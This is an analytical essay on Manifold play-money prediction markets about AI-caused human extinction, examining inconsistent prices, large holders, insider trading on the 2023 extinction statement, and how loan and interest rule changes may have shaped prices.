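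The events of 2026 make a better test because some were unexpected. According to The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes a tweet by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, who put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes a similar figure to an Anthropic "whistleblower", but for the shorter period before the 2030 World Cup. It also reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed calls to slow AI development.

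It's unclear how far these warnings should have moved Manifold's prices, or in which direction. A trader who accepts a chance of a little over 10% by 2036 has only a modest reason to buy YES in a 2100 market at 14%, since there would be another 64 years of risk to add. If she accepts the Irish Times' figure of a little over 10% by 2030, Randall's market looks far too low at its early-2025 price and Yudkowsky's slightly too high. The numbers that alarmed newspaper readers in September 2026 had been visible on Manifold for years, so a sharp rise would have to come from newcomers or from traders who had thought the old prices exaggerated and then changed their minds.

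Press coverage of extinction brings new traders to the extinction markets, and their bets can move a price even if no existing trader has learned anything. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, random bets still affected prices after 60 days, which suggests that one or two people could easily cause a price difference that is still there a week after an event. A convincing test of whether traders had learned something from the event would need several markets to move together and stay at their new prices. It would also need a comparison with long-running markets on other subjects, in case traders had just received more mana to spend.

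Metastable's side market covers the third quarter of 2026, which includes both the hack and the resignation. Its result will show whether the price rose back above its level of three years earlier during those months. A rise from 8% to 18% would count as no change.

### Five per cent and thirteen per cent for the same event

In early 2025, Yudkowsky's market on extinction by 2030 stood at 13% and Randall's at 5%. If the two questions describe the same event, at most one of these prices can match its probability.

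The difference in wording explains little of the gap. "By 2030" might include the year 2030, which "before 2030" excludes, but at a constant yearly risk, adding that year to Randall's market would only raise its price from 5% to 6%. The creators could also define wiping out humanity differently, but only a very unusual definition would explain the other seven points.

Thin trading is a better explanation for some markets than for these two, which are among the better-known on the site. Still, closing the gap would not take much mana. If Randall's market had the liquidity of the deep market in the earlier example, Ṁ4,700 spent on YES would raise it from 5% to 13%. Moving Yudkowsky's market down to 5% would take about Ṁ53,000 on NO.

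In ordinary markets, traders would close this gap for profit. A trader could buy a YES share in Randall's market for Ṁ0.05 and a NO share in Yudkowsky's for Ṁ0.87. She would pay Ṁ0.92 in total and receive Ṁ1 whatever happened, and purchases like hers would bring the prices together. Here, however, a moderator will cancel Yudkowsky's market at the start of 2027, and she will only get her Ṁ0.87 back. If humanity is still alive in 2030, her YES share in Randall's market will be worthless, and she will have lost Ṁ0.05 unless she sold that share first. The gap can therefore last for years even if every trader has noticed it.

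The remaining explanations are Yudkowsky's fame and the different payouts for NO. If his fame attracts worried traders, they might also know more about AI than the average trader, so their presence alone doesn't make 5% the better estimate. Alternatively, NO buyers may hold down the price in Randall's market because it is the only one of the two where they can collect.

The history gives some support to the second explanation. Randall's market was apparently at 25% in June 2023, and Yudkowsky's was at 21% that September. Yudkowsky was already famous, so it is hard to see why his name would add eight points in 2025 but none in 2023. By 2025, however, Randall's NO buyers had become willing to accept a much lower yield. But the two readings from 2023 are more than three months apart, and worried traders may also have moved from Randall's market to Yudkowsky's. They had a good reason to do so,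 because if humanity survives, YES holders who stay to the end get their stake back in Yudkowsky's market and lose it in Randall's.

Another market from early 2025, on the chance of human extinction if artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived by 2030, fits better with Yudkowsky's price. It stood at 32% and also ended before the date in question. If superintelligence is the only route to extinction by 2030, and all three markets have the same deadline, Yudkowsky's 13% implies a 41% chance that superintelligence arrives by then, and Randall's 5% implies 16%. People reasonably held both views in early 2025, so the comparison can't show which price was closer to the truth. The agreement with Yudkowsky's market may only mean that markets designed in the same way attract the same traders.

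### Ninety years for one percentage point

The markets with later deadlines have a different problem. Scrooge McDuck writes that in an ideal world the slope of AI deaths would resemble the bond market's yield curve, which shows interest rates on loans of different lengths. Extinction prices for successive deadlines should form a similar curve, which can't slope downwards because an extinction before 2060 is also one before 2150. The difference between two prices is the chance that extinction comes between the two dates.

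In early 2025 the markets for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. The right-hand column below shows where they would have stood if the yearly risk implied by a price of 12% for 2060 had continued:

| Deadline | Price in early 2025 | Price at constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 12–13% | 12% |
| 2080 | 12–13% | 18% |
| 2100 | 12–13% | 24% |
| 2150 | 12–13% | 37% |

If the price was 12% for extinction by 2060 and 13% for extinction by 2150, the risk over those ninety years would be about 1.1%, assuming humanity survived to 2060. The yearly risk would be nearly thirty times lower after 2060 than before it. Manifold rounds to whole percentages, so the true difference between the two prices could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. Yudkowsky's 13% for 2030 is the same as the price for 2150, which leaves no risk for the 120 years in between.

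Someone could consistently believe something like this. On one common view, the danger lies in the first few years after AI systems overtake people. Either those systems kill everyone fairly quickly, or people learn to control them, or governments keep anyone from building them. The risk would then be concentrated around the time AI overtakes people, which most traders expect well before 2060. Starting from Randall's 5% for 2030, the curve would rise seven or eight points by 2060 and then stop rising. That forecast is defensible, but it requires near certainty that superhuman AI will arrive by 2060 or that it will be safe if it comes later, and few people are that sure of either.

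There is less reason to read the flat curve as what traders believe, because they gain nothing by correcting it. A trader could buy a YES share for 2150 at Ṁ0.13 and a NO share for 2060 at Ṁ0.88, for a total of Ṁ1.01. Exactly one share pays Ṁ1 if extinction comes before 2060 or if humanity survives past 2150, and both pay if extinction comes between the two dates. For a net cost of Ṁ0.01, she has a claim to an extra Ṁ1 if humanity dies out during those ninety years. Anyone who put the chance of that above 1% would want the trade, if mana had no other use in the meantime and somebody could collect. But the extra Ṁ1 is paid only if humanity is extinct, so nobody would be alive to collect it.

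Scrooge McDuck believes that prices like these "trade more like opinion polls". If so, the curve might be flat because people asked separately about 2080 and 2150 give the same answer to both, treating each as the question of whether AI will kill everyone. A user who opens a market for 2150 may also copy the price from the busy one for 2100. The flat curve fits the resale and conviction readings too, because under either, the exact year matters little when it is far away.

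In markets on smaller disasters, where most traders would survive to collect, prices did rise with later deadlines. In early 2025, the price was 32% for a disaster "directly attributable to AI" that caused a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. A similar question with a 2070 deadline and a damage threshold ten times higher was at 44%. The questions also differ in wording, but the higher damage threshold should have lowered the price of the later one.

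Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* puts all the dates into one market. Its answers cover successive periods and their prices add up to 100%, so the cumulative probability has to rise unless traders give the later periods nothing. In February 2026 it was 3% by 2030, 36% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. This shape is much more natural than the flat one, but the levels mean little because the market had only eight traders and a total volume of Ṁ338. No one had traded for eight months, so every price was the same as in June 2025.

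Harford describes forecasts that AI systems produce for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The forecasts put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. The probabilities are higher for the later date and the broader definition, as they should be, but this doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

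### Any cause and AI alone

In 2023, jack's Manifold market on human extinction from any cause gave a lower probability than Randall's market on extinction caused by AI. This broke the rule that a wider definition should be at least as probable as a narrower one, since any extinction caused by AI also counts as extinction from any cause. The exact gap on the day jack commented on it is unknown, but it could have been as much as ten points, with jack's market at about 14% and Randall's somewhere below 25%.

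He gave two reasons. The first was the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than the general claim that includes it. "AI wipes out humanity" brings to mind how extinction would happen, so it can seem more likely than "humans go extinct." He thought this mistake was especially common in forecasts of extinction. His second reason was that the incentives that normally correct mistakes in a prediction market work badly when the question is about everyone's death.

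The wording could explain part of the gap. A single known survivor would make jack's market resolve NO, while Randall might count a catastrophe that left a few people in bunkers as wiping out humanity. This difference matters more if near-extinctions often leave survivors. A Metaculus forecast that jack cites gives a 40% chance of extinction if the population falls by 95%, so most such collapses would leave survivors. However, a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive, and it would be strange to say that AI had wiped out humanity. Uploading has the opposite effect, because jack's market would resolve YES if every human had become software, which a trader might not consider a wipe-out. Wording alone probably can't reverse the order of the two prices by much.

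The markets may also have had different traders. People worried about AI will search for a market on AI, while a general question on extinction may attract more people thinking of nuclear war or asteroids. One commenter on jack's market, for example, considered both nuclear war and AI and found no plausible mechanism for extinction this decade. He thought total extinction was about ten times less likely than a catastrophe, whose probability he already put in the low single figures.

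The commenter was answering a calculation by jack, who had multiplied five Metaculus forecasts together:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| A weak form of general AI by the start of 2027 | 50% |
| Superintelligence within three years of that | 48% |
| A bad outcome from superintelligence | 50% |
| An AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill 95% | 75% |
| Extinction follows a fall of 95% | 40% |

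The product is 3.6%, but jack argued that the real figure should be much higher because the steps are correlated. If general AI comes early, for example, superintelligence is likely to come sooner too. He thought 14% was higher than most forecasts but not absurd. Metaculus's direct forecasts are much lower. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) stood at 2% in October 2025, and *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which covers every cause, stood at 1% that November.

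Prices also conflict in markets whose winners would be alive to collect. In early 2025, traders put the chance that AI would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 at 56%, and the chance that it would kill at least 1,000 at 55%, although the second can't be less likely than the first. Each market had fewer than fifteen traders, and a one-point discrepancy is about what one might expect when nobody keeps the two prices consistent. The gaps between the extinction markets were several times larger, even though those markets had many more traders.

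There is a wider gap with Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which counts only deaths that fall within three months of each other. That market stood at 5% in March 2025, while Yudkowsky's market on the death of everyone had recently been at 13%. Low trading activity would be enough to explain the gap, since only seven people had traded and the volume was Ṁ605. An extinction that took longer than three months might also not count, though Yudkowsky has usually described a quick one.

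A comment there, evidently by Yudkowsky, gives a better reason. In most cases where AI kills that many people, he argues, it kills everyone, and then nobody settles the bet. Traders are therefore betting only on the case where AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold keeps running. He didn't think that very likely, and suggested it would probably take a person using a less advanced AI to create a pandemic. On this reasoning, 5% for a disaster with survivors and 13% for extinction don't contradict each other, even though the first question, read literally, includes almost every case of the second.

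## Who trades and how much a few large holders matter

A few rich users could have caused several of the odd prices described above, such as the fall in Randall's market from 25% to 5% or the near-identical prices for 2060 and 2150. Manifold's public data interface shows every user's total profit or loss, and someone who queried it for a market on the site identified Isaac King as the user who had lost the most mana. Wealth is harder to measure because, as another user explains on Manifold, the interface readily gives people's uninvested balances but not the total that includes mana in markets.

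Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of holdings in the extinction markets, so the size of the largest positions and their share of the total are unknown. The only evidence of concentration is testimony from a few users and one member of staff, plus at most a hint from the published totals. In Dillard's market on 2100, volume is about Ṁ5,200 per trader, compared with Ṁ740 in his basketball market. New users start with Ṁ1,000, so much of the trading must come from people who have more than that or who use the same mana many times.

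### Catnee's YES shares

The Manifold employee who quoted the 25% price in mid-2023 thought it represented users' beliefs reasonably well, with a good amount of buying on both sides. The employee's main doubt was the number of YES shares that a user called Catnee held, but the price seemed fairly stable and no huge limit orders were holding it there.

The comment doesn't give the number of shares. To see how much it matters, suppose Randall's market had the liquidity of the deep market in the earlier example, and that Catnee sold everything at 25% with no limit orders in the way:

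| YES shares sold | Mana received | YES price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Ṁ2,250 | 20% |
| 50,000 | Ṁ7,770 | 9% |
| 89,000 | Ṁ10,400 | 5% |

Under Manifold's formula, the final price doesn't depend on the order of the trades. The last column therefore also shows what the price would be if Catnee had never bought and everyone else had made the same trades. They probably wouldn't have, since some of the NO buyers presumably bought because Catnee had pushed the price up. Still, a single position of 89,000 shares would be enough to explain the whole difference between 25% and 5%. At the displayed price those shares are worth Ṁ22,250, more than twice what a quick sale would bring, so a large holder has a good reason not to sell.

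According to an Effective Altruism Forum member with the username Manifold user, Catnee won more than anyone else in a market called Whales vs Minnows and then lost it all on bad predictions. If Catnee sold extinction shares to cover losses elsewhere, the price in Randall's market would have fallen without anybody changing their mind about AI. The price fall could also have caused some of the losses. A drop from 25% to 5% cuts the value of a YES position by four fifths, so Catnee's bet in Randall's market may have been one of the bad predictions. The dates of Catnee's trades would show which explanation is right.

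### The cost of holding a price

The reply about Catnee was part of an argument over a stronger claim by Robin, a regular Manifold user apparently unconnected to the economist Robin Hanson. In *Manifold markets isn't very good*, Robin (2024) complained that a few very rich people had pegged the price at the level they wanted in a handful of long-term markets, often on AI extinction. Robin wrote that they did this even though it was practically guaranteed to lose them mana, perhaps because they thought it right to draw attention to the risk.

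Robin must have had YES buyers in mind, because the loss is guaranteed only for them. Traders who hold the price up by buying YES lose their whole stake if humanity survives and can't collect if it goes extinct. Holding the price down means buying NO, which makes a profit if humanity survives.

A trader can keep a low price from falling by spending much less than the people betting against her. Suppose a worried trader leaves a limit order to buy Ṁ10,000 of YES at 14%. Anyone who bets on NO at that price trades with her. For each pair of shares, she pays Ṁ0.14 and the sceptic pays Ṁ0.86, so her order can absorb 71,429 shares, and sceptics have to spend Ṁ61,429 to use it up. Without her order, spending that much on NO in the deep market would have pushed the price below 5%. At the 2023 exchange rate, her order would have cost $100 and the bets needed to use it up would have cost $614.

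The advantage is greater at lower prices. The last two columns show what sceptics would earn per year if they bought NO from her in mid-2026 and held it to the end:

| YES price held | NO needed to use up a Ṁ10,000 order | Yearly return on NO, market ending in 2030 | Yearly return on NO, market ending in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Ṁ190,000 | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| 14% | Ṁ61,429 | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 25% | Ṁ30,000 | 8.6% | 0.4% |

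The worried trader's opponents may have enough mana to fill her order and still leave it alone because, as Scrooge McDuck notes, they can get higher annual returns elsewhere. A sceptic could profit sooner if the order runs out and the price drops, because NO shares bought at Ṁ0.86 would then gain value. But whoever bets first has to wait for others to fill the rest of the order, and the worried trader can place another in the meantime. An order holding a 2030 market at 25% should attract opponents fairly soon, while one holding a 2100 market at 14% could last for decades.

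Holding the price down takes much more mana than holding it up. A sceptic with Ṁ10,000 who wants to keep the price from rising above 14% can absorb only Ṁ1,628 of YES bets. Rich sceptics can do this too, and they lose only the use of their mana while they wait.

Robin's claim is plausible, but Robin named no traders, orders or markets to support it. The staff member's remark a year earlier about limit orders doesn't refute it, since it concerned one market at one moment, and a determined trader can also hold a price by buying again after each fall. If anyone was pegging Randall's market at 25%, they had stopped by early 2025. The markets for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 are better candidates for pegging, because their prices are nearly identical, as they would be if the same few people had left orders at the same level in each.

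A Manifold user replied to Robin's post, mostly about how wealth is distributed across the site. The user argued that people who had grown rich without forecasting well had mostly lost their mana, and that Manifold had also reduced the value of old balances. On extinction markets, the user conceded the point about incentives, saying they would fail on any platform "because you'd be dead". Robin told another commenter that many accounts still owed more than they owned, and that a few of these, made rich by odd markets about other markets, substantially influenced extinction prices. Both could be right, since mana may be sensibly distributed across the site as a whole while two or three people dominate a market that most good forecasters avoid.

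Robin also pointed out that people can predict extinction for free on Metaculus. On Manifold, even a trader with perfect foresight has to tie up mana to warn others, so the only worried people who affect the price are those willing to do that.

### Where large traders get their mana

A price that gives rich users more influence makes sense if people become rich by forecasting well. Kelly bettors who start out equal will, over many markets, end up with wealth that reflects their accuracy. On Manifold there have been plenty of other ways to get mana:

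| Source of mana | How it works | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Users pay dollars | Still open |
| Bonuses for creators | Manifold rewarded questions that attracted many traders | Ended by mid-2024; creators now pay for their own liquidity and earn a small fee |
| "Whalebait" | Users bet on what rich users will spend or do | Manifold hides these markets and leaves them out of its profit rankings |
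| Personal markets | Users bet on tasks they have set themselves, then do them | Still allowed, but without the bonuses that made them profitable for everyone |
| Old news | Users bet after the answer is public but before the market closes | Still open, with smaller rewards |
| Extra accounts | Users pass the free starting mana to their main account, or abandon an account in debt | Manifold bans people it catches |

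Some of this required little forecasting. In an early example, a user called Joel, who had reached the top of Manifold's leaderboard, bet that users would donate between $5,000 and $10,000. The total came to $5,004, and in an interview with Manifold he more or less admitted that he had chosen the size of his own donation to bring the total into that range.

Whales vs Minnows, created by Isaac King, was the largest whalebait market and supplied half of the top trader's profit at the time, according to the reply to Robin. That trader still ranked third after Manifold stopped counting whalebait profits, so some people were good at both whalebait and other markets. Marcus, the second-biggest winner in Whales vs Minnows, also kept his mana and gave away more than he had won there. Top forecasters such as jack who also created popular questions had about ten times the wealth of the top creators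 who weren't top forecasters, according to the same reply.

These comparisons are reassuring about the site in general, though Robin objected to judging skill by total profit. Someone who starts with a windfall of Ṁ1,000,000 and earns 3% makes Ṁ30,000. A newcomer who turns Ṁ1,000 into Ṁ20,000 ranks lower despite a far higher rate of return. Robin thought former whalebait winners should show a good rate of return before anyone treated them as good forecasters. Loans make skill even harder to judge, because they let people bet mana they never earned. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reports that one user ended up Ṁ5 million in debt.

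The price in an extinction market can depend more on how mana is distributed than on what any one trader believes. In the earlier example of three Kelly bettors, the price was 14% because the trader with Ṁ8,000 put the risk at 5%. If the trader who put the risk at 80% had the Ṁ8,000 instead, and the other two had Ṁ1,000 each, the price would be 66.5%, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. If the Ṁ8,000 came from a lucky whalebait bet, the 52.5-point difference contains no information about AI.

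Ordinary markets eventually correct for undeserved wealth, as they seem to have done with Catnee, but until they do, that wealth also affects the extinction prices. Even well-earned mana is weak evidence of good judgment about extinction. A user may have won it on elections and basketball, where she found out within months whether she was right, and that record doesn't show how well she can estimate a risk over seventy years.

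Robin suggested that Manifold could either use taxes to make users' influence more equal, or keep displaying the market price and sell a better probability calculated by an algorithm. In one of its forecasts, Metaculus already weights people by their past accuracy. Such weights would reduce the influence of mana that people bought or won by luck, but they would have to be based on people's records on other questions, because nobody has a record of being right about human extinction.

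### A market that insiders could win

The May 2023 market on the AI extinction statement is the best evidence that people who work on AI trade on Manifold and can profit there from what they know. The user who opened it, Quinesweeper, also opened two others on the statement, with deadlines at the end of June and the end of July. On the first day only one user, firstuserhere, bought YES. He worked on AI and suspected that a letter existed, but didn't know when it would come out. The market was so thin that his bets of about Ṁ300, or $3, caused visible jumps, which other traders then reversed.

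Better-informed buyers soon followed. A user called Hyperion saw the text, the signatories and the release date, told two friends on 23 May, and all three bet heavily on YES. Hyperion later said that some of the YES buyers were recognisably from the AI field, while most of the NO buyers weren't, and that many AI markets on Manifold were "heavily insider traded". Firstuserhere recognised some of the new buyers as former colleagues and got the date from them privately.

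The price still stayed near 50% for several days, partly because some traders who were close to certain of the answer didn't want to reveal it. According to the Manifold staff member's account, which draws on conversations with those involved, a few insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheap shares. They and others filled the comments with jokes, and some users concluded that there was no statement and that people were buying YES for fun. Meanwhile two traders, Mira and MayMeta, placed limit orders on both sides, for example YES at 40% and NO at 60%, and earned the difference whenever both orders filled.

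Jack, one of the best forecasters on the site, worked out most of the truth but still lost mana on the May market. He was 95% sure somebody had inside information. He also noticed that firstuserhere would pay up to 90% in the June and July markets but only 30–40% in the May market until the last days, so he inferred that the release date was uncertain. On 29 May he put the chance of a release by the end of the month at 55% and bet on NO. His YES shares in the two later markets recovered some of the loss.

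The price became accurate at the end because knowledge was worth so much to traders. Mira stopped earning the difference between buy and sell orders and put over Ṁ150,000, about $1,500, into YES. Katja Grace, who writes about AI and had signed the statement, stayed up until two in the morning refreshing the page where she expected the statement to appear. She bought as soon as it did, pushing the price up to 92% in the final jump. The market resolved YES soon afterwards, and the insiders collected their winnings.

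An extinction market lacks almost all the conditions that made the statement market work. Some traders had already read the statement, but no one has comparable knowledge of whether AI will kill everyone. A researcher at an AI company may know about an alarming test result before the public does, but she still has to guess what will follow from it. If she expects extinction, she can't collect on a correct bet, so she has no reason to stay up until two in the morning or stake Ṁ150,000. Traders on the losing side of the statement market also lost their mana within eleven days, whereas people who underestimate the risk in an extinction market never lose mana for it.

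An insider could still profit by reselling shares. People who knew about the May 2023 statement in advance could have tried this in the extinction markets, but they would have had to guess whether a warning signed by famous researchers would raise the price.

The statement market transferred mana to people in the AI field, who probably worry about extinction more than the average Manifold user. If they spent some of it on YES in Randall's market, the price there would have risen because they had more mana to spend, and anyone watching could have mistaken the rise for a response to the statement.

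## Loans and rule changes as a test of the prices

Manifold also gives traders more mana to spend by lending it against shares they already hold. They repay the loan when they sell the shares or the market resolves. Manifold stopped lending in 2024, resumed by about mid-2025 and changed the terms several times in January 2026. If traders avoid buying NO in the extinction markets because it ties up their mana, these changes should have moved the prices.

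### How a loan works

An old version of Manifold's FAQ, from before May 2024, gives the daily rate as 2%. Every night, a trader got back 2% of whatever part of her stake Manifold had not already lent her. On a stake of Ṁ1,000, she received Ṁ20 the first night, then 2% of the remaining Ṁ980, or Ṁ19.60, and so on. After *t* days, the amount still tied up was

1,000 × 0.98^t

The borrower paid no interest. Manifold's FAQ says the loans were meant to make it worthwhile to bet on markets that take months or years to resolve.

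Manifold has also used other loan rates. Grugett's *Loans2*, a change to the site's code, replaced an even older system with weekly loans. In the comments on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026), one user remembers a daily rate of 4% "a long time ago" and notes that the rate has just fallen from 1.5% to 1%.

Under the rules of April 2026, Manifold lends 1–3% of a position's value each day, depending on the user's subscription. The daily amount no longer shrinks, because the percentage applies to the whole position, including the part already covered by loans. The user travis checked this in January on a position worth Ṁ2,090 with an existing loan of Ṁ142, and the next loan was Ṁ21. Lending stops when the trader has got back what she paid for the shares, or earlier if her loans on that market reach 5% of her equity (the value of all her shares minus all her loans).

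For a stake of Ṁ1,000 whose market value doesn't change, these amounts stay tied up:

| Loan terms | After 30 days | After 180 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the remaining stake (before May 2024) | Ṁ545 | Ṁ26 | Ṁ1 |
| No loans (from May 2024) | Ṁ1,000 | Ṁ1,000 | Ṁ1,000 |
| 1.5% of the remaining stake (until about January 2026) | Ṁ635 | Ṁ66 | Ṁ4 |
| 1% of the remaining stake (early January 2026) | Ṁ740 | Ṁ164 | Ṁ26 |
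| 1% of the whole position (April 2026), equity of Ṁ20,000 or more | Ṁ700 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, equity of Ṁ10,000 | Ṁ700 | Ṁ500 | Ṁ500 |

A newcomer who puts her entire starting balance into one extinction market can now borrow only about Ṁ50 against it.

Now suppose that two traders each put Ṁ1,000 into a market on the year 2100 at a price of 14%, and that Manifold has since lent both of them the full amount back:

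| | YES holder | NO holder |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 7,143 | 1,163 |
| If she sells at 14% | Ṁ1,000, all of which repays the loan | Ṁ1,000, all of which repays the loan |
| If humanity survives | Receives nothing and owes Ṁ1,000 | Receives Ṁ1,163, repays Ṁ1,000 and keeps Ṁ163 |
| If humanity is extinct | Nobody collects her winnings or her debt | Nobody collects her debt |

A holder with a free loan gains nothing by selling at the price she paid, and she would lose the loan. Holders who would otherwise want their mana out can therefore keep their shares for decades, so the price may barely move.

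### Why loans could push the price either way

For a NO buyer, loans remove most of the cost of waiting. At 2% a day, she gets her stake back after an average of 50 days, and going without it for 50 days costs her about 0.7% of it if she could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Her profit, however, still arrives only when the market resolves. Call the fraction of her stake that she loses by waiting *k*. If she is confident that humanity will survive, NO is worth buying when

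P · e^(−rT) > k(1 − P)

The left side is her profit per share, discounted because it is *T* years away, and the right side is the cost of waiting for her stake. The YES prices above which she should have bought NO on 30 April 2024, the last day of the old loans, were these:

| Return available elsewhere | Market ends at the start of | With 2% loans | Without loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 2030 | 0.9% | 25% |
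| 5% a year | 2100 | 23% | 98% |
| 10% a year | 2030 | 2.3% | 43% |
| 10% a year | 2100 | 96% | 99.9% |

Loans should therefore lower the price of a 2030 market considerably, and ending them should let it rise. The effect on a 2100 market depends much more on what traders can earn elsewhere, because loans don't make the profit arrive any sooner.

Loans also help people who expect the world to end, since they can use the mana now and will never have to repay it. Martin Randall made this argument in about 2023, when a critic asked how Yudkowsky could settle another of Randall's markets, due in 2030, if he had been turned into paperclips. Randall replied that most people didn't expect the world to end by then and would bet as normal. He added that Manifold's loans were free, so somebody who somehow knew the end was coming before 2030 could borrow to bet freely on later markets. He said real-money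 markets offered nothing similar.

He was right that loans make such bets cheap, but they don't give a trader a reason to choose YES. She gets the same loan on Ṁ1,000 of NO, and Manifold never lends her more than she staked, so she ends up no richer than if she hadn't bet. Loans reduce the penalty for betting sincerely without adding a reward, which matters if people already want to bet what they believe or display their conviction.

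A YES buyer could borrow much more under the old loan system by putting each loan back into the same market. Suppose she started with Ṁ10,000 on YES, and each day Manifold lent her 2% of the part of her stake it hadn't already lent back. The first loan would be Ṁ200, and spending it on more YES shares would bring that part back up to Ṁ10,000. She would get another Ṁ200 the next night, and after a year she would have bought Ṁ83,000 of YES in total. Grugett's code calculated loans from the amount invested rather than the sale value, so a falling price wouldn't have stopped her.

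The old FAQ mentions no limit on loans per market, though Manifold had one by January 2026. NO buyers could borrow in the same way, but at a price of 14% they need six mana to match each mana spent on YES. Under the current limit, a trader needs Ṁ1.46 million in equity to borrow Ṁ73,000 against a single market.

### The changes of 2024 and 2026

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2024 | Last day of the old free loans |
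| 1 May 2024 | Ṁ1,000 now buys a $1 donation to charity, instead of Ṁ100 |
| By about mid-2025 | Free daily loans are back |
| Early January 2026 | The daily loan falls from 1.5% to 1% of the remaining stake |
| From 10 January 2026 | Paid "margin" loans and 5% yearly interest on holdings; free daily loans stop briefly and return |
| Soon afterwards | Interest ends, and margin loans become a subscribers' benefit |
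| By April 2026 | Free loans of 1–3% a day of a position's full value, with the limits described above |

The 2024 changes were part of a plan to let users win cash. In *Why pivot*, SG wrote on Manifold's behalf that the site wasn't working as a business. Users had bought about $130,000 of mana but were on course to take out more than $500,000 in donations, mostly funded by a grant. If mana could lead to cash prizes, Manifold would have to treat it as a debt. SG called changing the exchange rate the least bad option.

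SG said this was not a devaluation, because users could first donate everything at the old rate, but in practice it was one for anyone who kept their mana. In *harfe's quick takes*, harfe urged people to donate before 1 May. Manifold also offered individual arrangements to users who couldn't sell a large portfolio within the week.

Manifold added interest on holdings later. In 2024, a market on the site gave a 13% chance that Manifold would pay interest on shares at close to the rate on US government debt. The market's creator argued that this would make long-term markets much more attractive. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) introduced interest of 5% a year, along with margin loans that cost 0.03% a day, or 11.6% a year with compounding.

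Three days earlier, in the comments on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a user called Sketchy had explained how to exploit interest. Sketchy would open a long-term market called "resolves YES", put almost a whole balance into it and use it as a piggy bank. Manifold soon withdrew the interest, partly because more users than expected were creating fake markets to collect it. It also thought the mana would be better used to promote the site in other ways, and that interest mattered less now that daily loans were back.

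Mana borrowed before January stayed interest-free, while new loans carry 11.6% annual interest. Traders who had already borrowed against extinction shares would lose their interest-free loans by selling, which is another reason for prices in these markets to stay where they are.

### What happened to the extinction prices

The prices closest to each change are these:

| Date | Loans | Randall's, before 2030 | Yudkowsky's, by 2030 | AI, before 2100 |
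|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 2023 | Free, probably 2% a day | 25% | 21% | unknown |
| Early 2025 | Ended in April 2024, possibly back | 5% | 13% | 12–13% |
| June 2026 | Free, at least 1% a day, with limits | unknown | unknown | 14% |

Both 2030 markets moved in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the cost of waiting determined the price. When loans ended, NO became much more expensive to hold, which should have let YES prices rise or at least slowed their fall. Instead, Randall's market fell from 25% to 5%, far more than the passage of time can explain.

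In June 2023, with 2% daily loans, holding NO in Randall's market was worth as much as putting the same mana into other bets that returned about 32% a year. By early 2025, without loans, the equivalent return was 1%. It's hard to believe that the returns available elsewhere on Manifold fell that far.

Manifold may have resumed lending before the early-2025 reading. In January 2026, a user who had tracked his finances since about mid-2025 said he had taken loans daily throughout that time. If Manifold was already lending 1.5% a day by early 2025, the equivalent return was about 14.5%. A fall from 32% to 14.5% is easier to believe, but lending would still have been slower than in 2023, so it can't have made NO more attractive.

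The fall fits the view that a few determined people were holding the price up with borrowed mana. Once the loans stopped, YES buyers like the one with Ṁ10,000 could no longer add to their positions every night, and sceptics could gradually push the price down by buying NO. This would also explain why the price in Randall's market was so high in 2023, when NO was cheap to hold. But nobody has shown that YES buyers in that market borrowed heavily, and Catnee's losses elsewhere could have lowered the price even if the loans had continued.

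Traders' expectations about loans also complicate this test. In a November 2024 copy of a Manifold market on whether Yudkowsky would win a bet about UFOs, a trader compared the market with similar ones on Polymarket. Prices there were several per cent even over much shorter periods, because nobody wanted to tie up money betting against UFOs. The trader thought the play-money price was less distorted because people expected Manifold's loans to come back. If NO buyers in the extinction markets expected the same, they had less reason to leave when loans ended.

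Manifold made many other changes in the same week. The tenfold cut in mana's donation value gave holders on both sides a reason to sell before 1 May. At a price of 25%, a NO share was worth three times as much to a charity as a YES share, so NO holders had more to gain from selling, which would have raised the price. People who expected human extinction had a separate reason to sell their YES shares and donate the proceeds, while a donation could still do some good. After the cut, traders may have been less careful or more willing to bet for show, because their mana was worth less to charity.

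*Manifold exploring real cash prizes* lists other changes that could have affected prices through liquidity. Manifold stopped adding up to Ṁ20 to a market's pool for each new trader. For the 814 traders in Dillard's market, that subsidy would have come to as much as Ṁ16,280. After April 2024, new traders no longer added any liquidity by joining a market, so later bets could move prices further than under the old rule. Manifold also ended payments between users, including private loans made that way.

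*Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported that Manifold would ban N/A resolutions, on which Yudkowsky's market depends. A trader who believed this might have expected the market to resolve normally and pay out NO. That would have made NO more attractive just as the end of loans made it less so, and could explain some of the fall from 21% to 13%. The same article reported that Austin Chen was leaving Manifold and that the site's growth and revenue were unimpressive. Traders who doubted that Manifold would last until 2030 had less reason to hold any long-term position.

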